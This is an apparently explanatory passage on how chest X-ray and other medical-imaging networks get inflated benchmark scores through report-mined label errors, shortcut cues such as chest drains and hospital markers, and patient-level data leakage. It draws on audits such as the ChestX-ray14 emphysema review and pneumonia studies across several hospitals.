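Reports also omit findings that ward staff already know about. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) notes that some say little more than "no change". A program that searches such a report for disease words finds none and labels the chest as clear, even if it is badly diseased. Intensive-care patients may have an X-ray every day and often have tubes and monitoring wires, so a network could learn to associate this equipment with a negative label.

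Some words are ambiguous. "Emphysema" usually means a lung disease in which the air sacs break down, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. "Pneumonia", "infiltration" and "consolidation" can all describe the same pale patch on a film. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues note in *CheXNet* (2017) that "pneumonia" is the appropriate word if the patient also has a fever and a cough, so two identical X-rays can get different labels if the patients had different symptoms.

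Finally, a report usually covers a whole study, which may include a frontal and a side view. A program that copies the study's label to each image will label some frontal views with findings that only the side view shows. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view. If the frontal view gives no hint of the finding, these errors are close to random for a network that receives only that view, so they lower its score but don't lead it to learn a false rule.

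### An audit of two datasets

ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health dataset, contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program extracted the labels, which cover 14 findings, from radiology reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 images for each finding and judged whether the label matched the image. He scored the labels under two rules, one permissive and one closer to how a doctor would use the finding.

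For most findings, the PPV of the labels was between 10% and 30% lower than in the dataset's documentation. Emphysema was an extreme case, with a PPV of 14%. The documentation's figures measured how well the program read reports, whereas Oakden-Rayner compared the labels with the images. A program can read a report correctly and still produce a label that doesn't match the image.

He also examined MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. Radiologists had labelled each study directly as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. These labels were more accurate overall, but they were unreliable for degenerative joint disease, with a sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 82%. Worn joints are common in older people, and some radiologists may have regarded them as normal for the patient's age. So labels made by people can also contain a pattern that a network could learn,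 because both age and wear are visible in the bones.

Oakden-Rayner was the audit's only reader, and another radiologist would have judged some images differently. With 50 images per finding, a measured PPV of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 37% to 63%. The audit reviewed images labelled positive, so it doesn't show how many cases the labels missed. He also didn't have the patients' clinical information, so he may have rejected some labels that were based on a CT scan or an earlier film. Rafferty and Rajan's 2025 audit, which covers more datasets, also found frequent disagreement between radiologists and the assigned labels.

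Oakden-Rayner's most important point is that a network scores higher on ChestX-ray14 by learning the label errors than by detecting the disease. Developers usually split the dataset at random, so the test labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels. Because the fault doesn't show in the score, he recommends that dataset makers look at the images and publish what they find.

### The emphysema labels

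Of the 50 images labelled "emphysema", 43 (86%) showed air under the skin and not the lung disease. A perfect detector of the lung disease would therefore have done badly on these labels. If the labels missed few true cases, the AUROC formula from the previous section gives

$$0.5 + (1 - 0.86 - 0)(1 - 0.5) = 0.57$$

For a detector that outputs only "present" or "absent", this holds whatever the errors look like, because its output depends only on the lung disease. Missed cases would lower the ceiling slightly. The small sample adds more uncertainty, since 7 correct labels out of 50 is compatible with a true PPV of about 7% to 26%. Even a PPV of 26% would raise the ceiling only to 0.63.

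CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.9371 for emphysema on its held-out test images, compared with a previous best of 0.829. It must have been predicting something other than the lung disease. A perfect detector of the disease could score that well only if at least 87% of the positive labels were correct.

Air under the skin is the most obvious feature that a network could learn from these labels. Suppose a network detected it perfectly but could not detect the lung disease, and no negative image showed such air. The network would rank the 86% of positive images that show the air above every negative one, and the other 14% no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5, or 0.93, very close to CheXNet's result. That doesn't prove that CheXNet relied on the air itself, because patients with air under the skin often have chest drains too, and a network could use those.

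The same research group soon produced some indirect evidence in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). They tested a successor, CheXNeXt, on 420 images from the same collection, this time labelled by the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists. Nine other radiologists read the images for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for five of the 14 findings.

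| Finding | CheXNet, mined labels | CheXNeXt, panel labels | Nine radiologists, panel labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.937 | 0.704 | 0.911 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.925 | 0.831 | 0.888 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.940 |
| Nodule | 0.780 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.823 |

The AUROC for emphysema fell by 0.23, far more than for any other finding, while the AUROC for nine of the 14 findings rose. We would expect a rise where the errors in the mined labels were mostly random, because random errors make a network's measured performance lower than its true performance. The comparison is imperfect because the networks and the test images both differ, and the 95% confidence interval for the emphysema result runs from 0.567 to 0.833.

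CheXNeXt's developers knew that the training labels were unreliable and used a first set of networks to correct them. But their rule kept every positive label and only added new ones, so it couldn't remove the wrong emphysema labels. They suggested that the network did badly because emphysema affects both lungs evenly and is harder to recognise than a local abnormality. That may be part of the explanation, but networks can learn the lung disease from X-rays when the labels describe it. *Explainable emphysema detection on chest radiographs with deep learning* reports AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 against individual radiologists' readings, although those networks also had the side view.

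### CheXNet's claim about radiologists

CheXNet became famous for its pneumonia result, which came from a separate test. Four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 images, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet and each radiologist against each of the other four readers. CheXNet's average F1 was 0.435 and the radiologists' was 0.387 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084).

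Each radiologist's average F1 included a comparison with CheXNet. Because F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as correct, the published figures imply that the radiologists' average F1 against one another was only about 0.37. The radiologists agreed poorly on this finding, and CheXNet agreed with them more, on average, than they agreed with each other, but that is not evidence that it found more pneumonia.

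Stanford Medicine's *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017) announced that CheXNet had outperformed each of four radiologists, judged by agreement with a majority vote. But in the CheXNet paper's pairwise comparison, one of the four scored 0.442, slightly above the network. According to Practical Patient Care, radiologists objected online that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis and that the X-ray is only one part of it. Oakden-Rayner wrote one of the critical analyses but thought the researchers had chosen their terms carefully. Their paper acknowledges that neither the network nor the radiologists had the side view or the patient's history.

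### Labels from language models

Large language models now do much of this reading, and they do it well. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025) describes using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract labels from reports of collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays. The labels were 98.1% to 99.0% accurate, and image networks trained on them had AUROCs above 0.90 for fractures. GPT-4o was worse at recognising hedged findings, and found only some of the cases that people had marked as uncertain.

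The accuracy figure measures how well GPT-4o read the reports. Other recent evaluations also measure how well a language model reads reports. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) scored its model on 687 reports that radiologists had labelled. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o to label 2,097 studies from MIMIC-CXR as diseased or not, and checked the labelling against a radiologist's annotations of 210 reports. A good language model should rarely miss a negation or confuse air under the skin with lung disease, but even a perfect reader can't recover the findings from a report that says only "no change".

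Jain and colleagues found that a labeller can read reports better without producing labels that better match the images. CheXbert, a language model, reads reports better than CheXpert's rule-based labeller, but measured against what radiologists saw in the images, both had a best weighted F1 of 0.55. VisualCheXbert, which was designed to infer from the report what the image shows, reached 0.73. Networks trained on its labels had a weighted AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the next best labels.

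Training methods meant to tolerate label errors don't yet solve the problem either. Ma and colleagues tested ten of them on seven datasets, three of which, including CheXpert, had real rather than simulated label errors. Performance fell substantially when the errors were frequent or real. Many of the methods treat labels that are hard to fit as suspect, which can remove rare diseases along with the errors. On a set of skin images with seven diagnoses and 20% image-dependent errors, one such method discarded all the correctly labelled images of two rare diagnoses early in training and then failed to recognise either diagnosis. Its best overall accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary training.

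### Counting the errors that a model repeats

Researchers can test directly whether a model has learned the label errors by finding mislabelled images in the test set and checking what the model predicts for them.

1. Draw a random sample of test images.
2. Have experts label the images without seeing the original labels or the model's answers.
3. Have other experts settle the cases where the new and original labels differ.
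4. Among the images whose original labels were wrong, count how often the model gives the same wrong answer.
5. Compare that rate with the model's error rate on images whose original labels were right.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 image labels are wrong. A model that detects disease with 95% accuracy, whether or not the label is right, makes about 5 errors on those 100 images and 45 on the other 900, so it agrees with 86% of the original labels. A second model repeats 70 of the 100 label errors and makes no other mistakes, so it agrees with 97%. The second model scores 11 points higher on the benchmark, but it misdiagnoses 70 patients while the first misdiagnoses 50. Its error rate is 70% where the labels are wrong and zero where they are right, which means it is predicting the labels.

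If 10% of the labels are wrong, relabelling about 100 images would be enough to expose a model that repeats most of the errors. Such a sample would contain about 10 wrong labels, and a detector that is 95% accurate would repeat four or more of 10 wrong labels in only about one sample in a thousand. Distinguishing a model that repeats 15% of the errors from one that repeats 5% takes 60 or 70 wrong labels, or 600 to 700 relabelled images at the same error rate. When the disease is rare, a simple random sample contains few positive labels, so it is better to sample the positive and negative labels separately and weight the results afterwards.

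Without step 3, a few expert misreadings can make a detector seem to repeat far more label errors than it does. Suppose the experts in step 2 independently misread 3% of the images. They will wrongly dispute 27 of the 900 correct labels and rightly dispute 97 of the 100 wrong ones. The honest detector agrees with the original label on about 26 of the 27, because those labels were right, and on about 5 of the 97. It would then seem to repeat about 31 of 124 label errors, or a quarter, when its real rate is 5%. The second group of experts should also get some undisputed images, so that they can't assume every label they review is faulty.

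Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes a procedure in which a panel of radiologists adjudicated the test labels and four others read the images separately for comparison. How well adjudication works depends on the finding. According to RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (2019), agreement among eight radiologists was above 90% for collapsed lungs and medical devices but low for pneumonia and consolidation. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, found reported disagreement rates of 5% to 40% across medical specialties. Images whose labels the experts can't settle belong in a separate group, because no label error has been established for the model to repeat.

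A high count could also mean that the mislabelled images are difficult, since faint disease can mislead both the original labeller and the model. Separate readers like those in the Google study can help test this. If radiologists who see only the images repeat 10 of the 100 label errors and the model repeats 70, difficulty can't explain most of the model's repeated errors. If the radiologists repeat 60, it probably can. Sorting the repeated errors by the wording of the report can also identify the cause, for example if many of the reports mention "subcutaneous emphysema".

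### Active label cleaning

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to send experts the labels most likely to be wrong. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a model on the existing labels and rank each image by

$$\text{priority} = -\ln p(\text{label}) - H(p)$$

Here *p*(label) is the probability that the model gives to the existing label, and the entropy *H*(*p*) measures the model's uncertainty across the possible labels. If an X-ray is labelled "pneumonia" and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 2%, the priority is about 3.8. If the model gives it 50%, the priority is zero, because the image is probably ambiguous and experts would need many votes to settle it. The images are then reviewed in order of priority, with different experts labelling each image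 until one label has a majority.

In simulations with 26,600 chest X-rays, 12.7% of which had wrong labels, this approach corrected errors up to four times as efficiently as choosing images at random. Bernhardt and colleagues also showed that test labels need cleaning because errors in them can reverse the ranking of two models. On a photograph benchmark where 40% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, one model beat another by 46.5% to 45.9% on the noisy labels but lost by 65.8% to 69.9% on the correct ones.

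The method is much worse at detecting a labelling artefact that the model has learned. If the model has learned to call air under the skin "emphysema", it may give that wrong label a probability of 98%. The image's priority is then about −0.08, which puts it near the bottom of the list, so no expert will look at it. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that models trained on noisy labels can learn the biases in those labels and fail to flag the errors. Ranking the images with a model trained on labels from a different source would help, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the model repeats.

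### When the label rests on other evidence

Relabelling from the image alone can turn some correct labels into wrong ones. For example, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a blood test and a faint shadow. A panel that has only the X-ray sees nothing convincing and changes the label to negative. A model that picked up the shadow agrees with the original label, so it is wrongly counted as repeating a label error. The problem is more serious when the original labels came from biopsy or CT, because that evidence may be much better than the panel's.

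One remedy is to give the experts everything the hospital knew, including later scans and laboratory results, while still hiding the label and the model's answer. This costs more, and experts who read the original report may adopt its mistakes. Another is to ask the experts only whether the finding is visible on the image. Their answer is then a fair standard for a narrower claim, but the comparison no longer tests whether the model detects the disease.

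The objection applies to Oakden-Rayner's audit too. Some of the 43 patients with air under the skin may also have had mild emphysema of the lungs that he couldn't see. But for a perfect detector of the lung disease to match CheXNet's score, at least 44 of the 50 patients would need to have had it. He saw it in 7, so another 37 would need to have had disease that a radiologist couldn't see on the X-ray but a perfect detector could.

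## Image cues that stand in for the disease

A model can also score well without detecting the disease, even when every label is correct. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many images correctly labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a network can match those labels by finding the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The drain is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in that dataset without being a sign of the disease. Relabelling wouldn't help, since a panel of radiologists would give the images the same labels.

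Arguments about shortcut features often run together three claims:

- The cue correlates with the label. Anyone can check this by counting images, without a model.
- The model encodes the cue, meaning that someone could recover it from the numbers the network computes internally.
- The model uses the cue, meaning that its output would change if the cue changed and the disease did not.

A cue can inflate a score only if the model uses it. Correlation and encoding make that possible, but they don't prove it.

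### Chest drains

Consider a program that detects a cue and nothing else. If the cue appears in a share *p* of the positive images and a share *q* of the negative ones, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

Suppose a program ranks images only by whether they show a drain, and that 80% of pneumothorax images and 5% of the others do. In random pairs of one image with pneumothorax and one without, only the pneumothorax image shows a drain 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95), and the program ranks these pairs correctly. In 23% of pairs, both images or neither show a drain, and the tie counts as half. The program ranks the remaining 1% wrongly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.76 + 0.115, or 0.875. Among patients without drains, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

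The 5% is an assumption, but the 80% comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). For that study, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes that a public reproduction of CheXNet made on ChestX-ray14. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on the patients who least need the model.

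The network had learned more than drains, or it would have scored 0.5 on the patients without them, but its internal features did encode drains. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simple clustering program on those features, one cluster of pneumothorax images had few errors and the other had many. Drains appeared in 84% of the first cluster and 17% of the second, although the program had no drain labels.

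The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 reflects more than the shortcut, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so the undrained ones are probably harder to see. The same paper describes a hip-fracture network that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that image difficulty is enough to explain. The three AUROCs are also slightly inconsistent. If they all used the same negative images, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.

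*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some evidence from CheXpert, where pneumothorax networks perform differently on men and women. The difference was significant with the natural distribution of chest drains but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain. That suggests the drains cause the difference, although balancing them probably also evens out severity. Editing the drain out of an image would separate the two explanations.

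### Reading race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can encode information that no radiologist knows how to see. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from both the original datasets and others. The AUROC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

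They then looked for an explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density with age 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together gave about 0.65. A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole, so the information wasn't confined to one region.

These networks had been trained to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues also tested whether a network trained to detect disease encodes race. They froze the network's weights, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race successfully, and they concluded that disease models are at risk of relying on race.

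Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this test can't show use. The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of internal features, and it can leave out information that the features contain. Suppose a network computes two features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which are independent and vary equally. The disease depends on their sum and some other characteristic on their difference. A new last layer could recover the other characteristic perfectly. But

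$$\text{cov}(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2) = \text{var}(x_1) - \text{var}(x_2) = 0$$

so the disease output is uncorrelated with it. The two tasks share features but not weights.

The patient counts that Glocker and colleagues publish also show that race could add little to AUROC. In CheXpert, 33% of scans from Black patients are labelled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for White patients and 42% for Asian patients, but only 7% of the scans are from Black patients. By the formula above, a program given only whether each patient was Black would have an AUROC of about 0.51 for this finding. In MIMIC-CXR it would be about 0.54. So race can't explain a very high AUROC here, but it could still shift one group's scores enough to cause missed diagnoses.

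Earlier studies found that chest X-ray networks make different kinds of error in different racial groups. Glocker and colleagues confirmed this, then resampled the test patients to even out age and disease rates between groups. The gaps shrank but did not disappear, so the make-up of the test set explains part of them. It is still unclear whether the rest comes from the networks using race.

### How cues get into images

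*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) recommends establishing the causal relationship between images and their labels. For a shortcut feature, this means tracing how the feature came to appear alongside the label.

| Origin | Chain of causes | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Disease → diagnosis → chest drain → image | Patients not yet treated |
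| Suspicion | Worrying appearance → doctor marks or measures the spot → ink or ruler in image | Patients no doctor has examined |
| Acquisition | Severe illness → patient can't be moved → portable scanner → image | Wards where everyone has a portable scan |
| Assembly of the dataset | Choice of source → label, and choice of source → look of the image | Almost anywhere outside the dataset |

Skin photographs are the usual example of a cue that reflects a clinician's suspicion. A dermatologist worried about a mole may circle it in ink or lay a ruler beside it before photographing it. If dermatologists marked 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles (both figures are invented), a program that detected only ink would have an AUROC of 0.70. Its output would reflect only the dermatologist's suspicion, but it would look like a real prediction because the ink, unlike a drain, is there before anyone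 has confirmed the diagnosis. The program would miss an unmarked melanoma photographed at home and flag a harmless mole that a surgeon had marked for removal.

Chest drains will accompany pneumothorax at nearly every hospital because they are used to treat it, so a model that relies on them can pass a test at a new hospital. When a cue is linked to the disease only by how the dataset was assembled, a model that relies on it should fail as soon as the sources change.

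### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested, for what they believed was the first time, whether chest X-ray networks work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks with CheXNet's design on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives the AUROCs for pneumonia.

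| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool and about 20% of the others, so a program given only the hospital should have an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and got 0.861.

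In about 73% of the pairs that make up the pooled AUROC, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the image without it comes from NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would order all of these pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs. If it also ranked images within each hospital as well as the real network did, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.93. The real network could therefore have reached its high pooled score without recognising pneumonia any better than its two lower scores indicate.

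A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but other parts of the image were also enough. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The best evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC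 rose to 0.899 on the held-out images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. Reversing the imbalance had a similar effect (0.849 and 0.683).

Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates was a labelling artefact, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Pooling the data inflated the network's internal score but doesn't seem to have made it worse at finding pneumonia, since the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana.

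A network can also detect a cue perfectly when that cue barely helps predict disease. One network identified whether Mount Sinai X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 images. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was significantly more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). But about 93% of these X-rays came from the wards, so predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.51.

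### COVID-19

In 2020 many developers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In the formula above, *p* is then 1 and *q* is 0, so any feature that identifies the source has an AUROC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images came from ChestX-ray14. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Valencia data, expecting fewer shortcuts because both the positive and the negative images came from one region. These networks also did very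 well on held-out Valencia images but much worse on the first dataset. The negative Valencia images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period, and these differences may have been enough to create shortcuts.

Simpler networks didn't generalise any better. Counting a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it didn't help either, so the drop in performance wasn't due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

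To test directly whether the network used the markers that show which side of the body is which, they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's as much. This is good evidence that the network used the markers on those two images, though it doesn't show how much of the overall score came from them.

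Allen School (2021), an announcement from the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that the models ignored clinically significant signs. The paper is more careful, noting that the models sometimes relied on the lungs and attributing a minority of their performance to real signs of disease.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found an even larger drop. They trained a network to distinguish German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the cues it had learned tended to give the wrong answer on the new images. They had cropped the images to the lungs to remove text and arrows, so at least some of the cues must have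 been inside the crop. When both patient groups came from Valencia, the AUROC was 0.96 on held-out images from the same source and 0.63 on images from other sources.

They also list about a dozen studies that compared COVID-19 patients, who were over 40 on average, with children aged one to five. A network could separate these groups by ribcage size.

Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. In its tests, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three datasets may still contain cues that the networks were not built to detect.

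### Newer imaging models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. Even with such varied training data, these models can encode which hospital an image came from. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models that analyse microscope images of tissue, using their benchmark PathoROB, which covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models had picked up differences in how laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy.

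PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, compares how strongly a model encodes the hospital with how strongly it encodes the biology. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the index measures how far the closeness of images in a model's internal features depends on the type of tissue or cancer rather than on the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that none was fully robust.

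Kömen and colleagues also built diagnostic models on the internal features to test whether those models used hospital information. One model classified clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because the tissue came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy samples. Models with a low robustness index tended to lose more accuracy at new hospitals. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, which promotes its own pathology model partly on its PathoROB results, but the benchmark and its data are public.

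*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training against differences in stain and scanner reduced the problem. The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, and many ended near 0.9. The models lost little of their ability to tell tissue classes apart.

Even scanners of the same make and model leave distinct traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four photoacoustic scanners of one type, which send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that the tissue emits in response. They found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors. After they corrected the visible faults in patient images from two of the scanners, a network still identified the scanner with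 an AUROC of 1.0. With squares three millimetres wide, about 1% of the picture, the AUROC was 0.98.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries, varying how strongly the scanner correlated with the disease. In one version, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.5. With equal numbers of patients in each group, that would mean 75% of the patients on one scanner were ill, compared with 25% on the other. The network trained on this version tended to classify patients on the first scanner as ill and those on the second as healthy. Its specificity differed between the scanners by an estimated 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 75), and its sensitivity by 31 points (0 to 62). When the correlation was complete, the network's answers depended only on the scanner.

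When the researchers removed the correlation between scanner and label, the network showed no significant difference between the scanners, and its AUROC stayed stable as the mix of patients in the test set changed. The scanner was still just as identifiable from the images, so the cue did no visible harm when it didn't predict the label. But with so few patients, a moderate difference between the scanners could have gone undetected.

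A cue can matter even when networks detect it imperfectly. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a study of 147 people with the same type of imaging, networks identified a patient's sex with an AUROC of only 0.75. Yet when networks were trained on data in which the disease was more common in one sex, their AUROC fell by up to 0.21 on a test set in which it was equally common in both sexes.

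Many published studies would miss such a fault. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies.

### When a cue is worth using

Doctors use context too, and some of the cues above carry real information. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it. At a hospital where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 72% chance of having it. At a hospital where the rate is 1.2%, the chance is 6%. Adjusting for the hospital is therefore correct, as long as the network is used only in those hospitals and their patients don't change. But the network's pooled AUROC shouldn't be read as a measure of how well it recognises pneumonia, and the adjustment can't be expected to work at other hospitals.

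Age and sex are more stable cues than the hospital where the image was taken. If a disease is more common in older people everywhere, a network that reads age from the bones will score higher everywhere. But a stable cue isn't necessarily a sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at new hospitals. A COVID-19 network could rely on either and keep part of its score in external validation without detecting COVID-19. Zech and colleagues make the same point about drains and portable scanners, which accompany disease in many hospitals but give staff no new information.

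Dismissing a feature because people can't see it would also be wrong. Glocker and colleagues point to networks that predict blood pressure, smoking and major heart problems from photographs of the retina. Other networks use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, and account for some of the racial differences in pain that doctors' readings had left unexplained. Researchers would have rejected these findings if they had accepted only features that a specialist recognises. But a scanner's noise pattern is also invisible to people, so a feature's invisibility doesn't show whether it reflects disease or an artefact.

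### Settling a disputed case

Someone who suspects that an accurate pneumonia detector relies on signs of a portable scanner can test this by changing those signs in the image while leaving the lungs unaltered. If the output stays the same, the detector doesn't rely on them. If it changes, the next question is whether the cue would be present, and would still mean the same thing, when doctors need the diagnosis. Chest drains and ink marks on the skin fail this second test because they appear only after a doctor has diagnosed or suspected the disease. Age passes, and a portable scanner may pass at some hospitals, but in an intensive-care unit where every patient has a portable scan, it can't separate patients with pneumonia from those without it.

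A cue that passes may still be useless if the doctor already knows it. Developers can check this by fitting a simple model to the age, sex and ward in patients' records, and measuring how much the network adds to it. There is little reason to run a network with an AUROC of 0.85 if it adds nothing to a simple model that reaches 0.84.

Testing for an image cue is harder when nobody can identify it, because nobody can edit it out of the images. In that case I would check whether the model performs as well on patients whom one department imaged on one scanner, since differences between scanners can't distinguish patients who shared one.

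Gichoya and colleagues ran a check of this kind, and their networks could still predict race from images taken with one type of equipment at one location. For a disease, the comparison should also match patients for age and sex, include only those not yet treated, and take its labels from evidence outside the image, such as a biopsy or later illness. If the network still separates the sick from the healthy, including at hospitals with other scanners, the feature is probably a real sign of the disease.

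## Repeated patients, duplicate images and reused test sets

A model can also score close to 100% because its training data included images of the test patients. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, using brain scans of 200 people who were each randomly labelled "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy". An MRI scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. When the researchers divided all the slices at random into training and test sets, three networks matched about 95% of the test labels. Accuracy was only about 50% when they kept each person's slices together in the same set.

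The networks must have reached 95% by learning what each person's slices looked like and repeating that person's label. The labels followed no rule, so neither a labelling artefact nor a shortcut feature can explain the score. This kind of data leakage can even raise a score above the label ceiling, because a network can memorise a wrong label from one slice and repeat it on another slice from the same person.

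### One patient on both sides of the split

In ChestX-ray14, 43% of the patients have more than one X-ray, and they supply 84% of the images, according to *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. If a developer put a random 80% of the images in the training set, between 80% and 84% of the test images would show a patient who also appears in the training set. When a test image comes from a patient with two X-rays, there is an 80% chance that the other one is in the training set. For patients with six or more, who supply 63% of the images, at least one other X-ray is almost certain to be there. Many of the patients with repeated X-rays were probably in intensive care, where daily X-rays may barely change.

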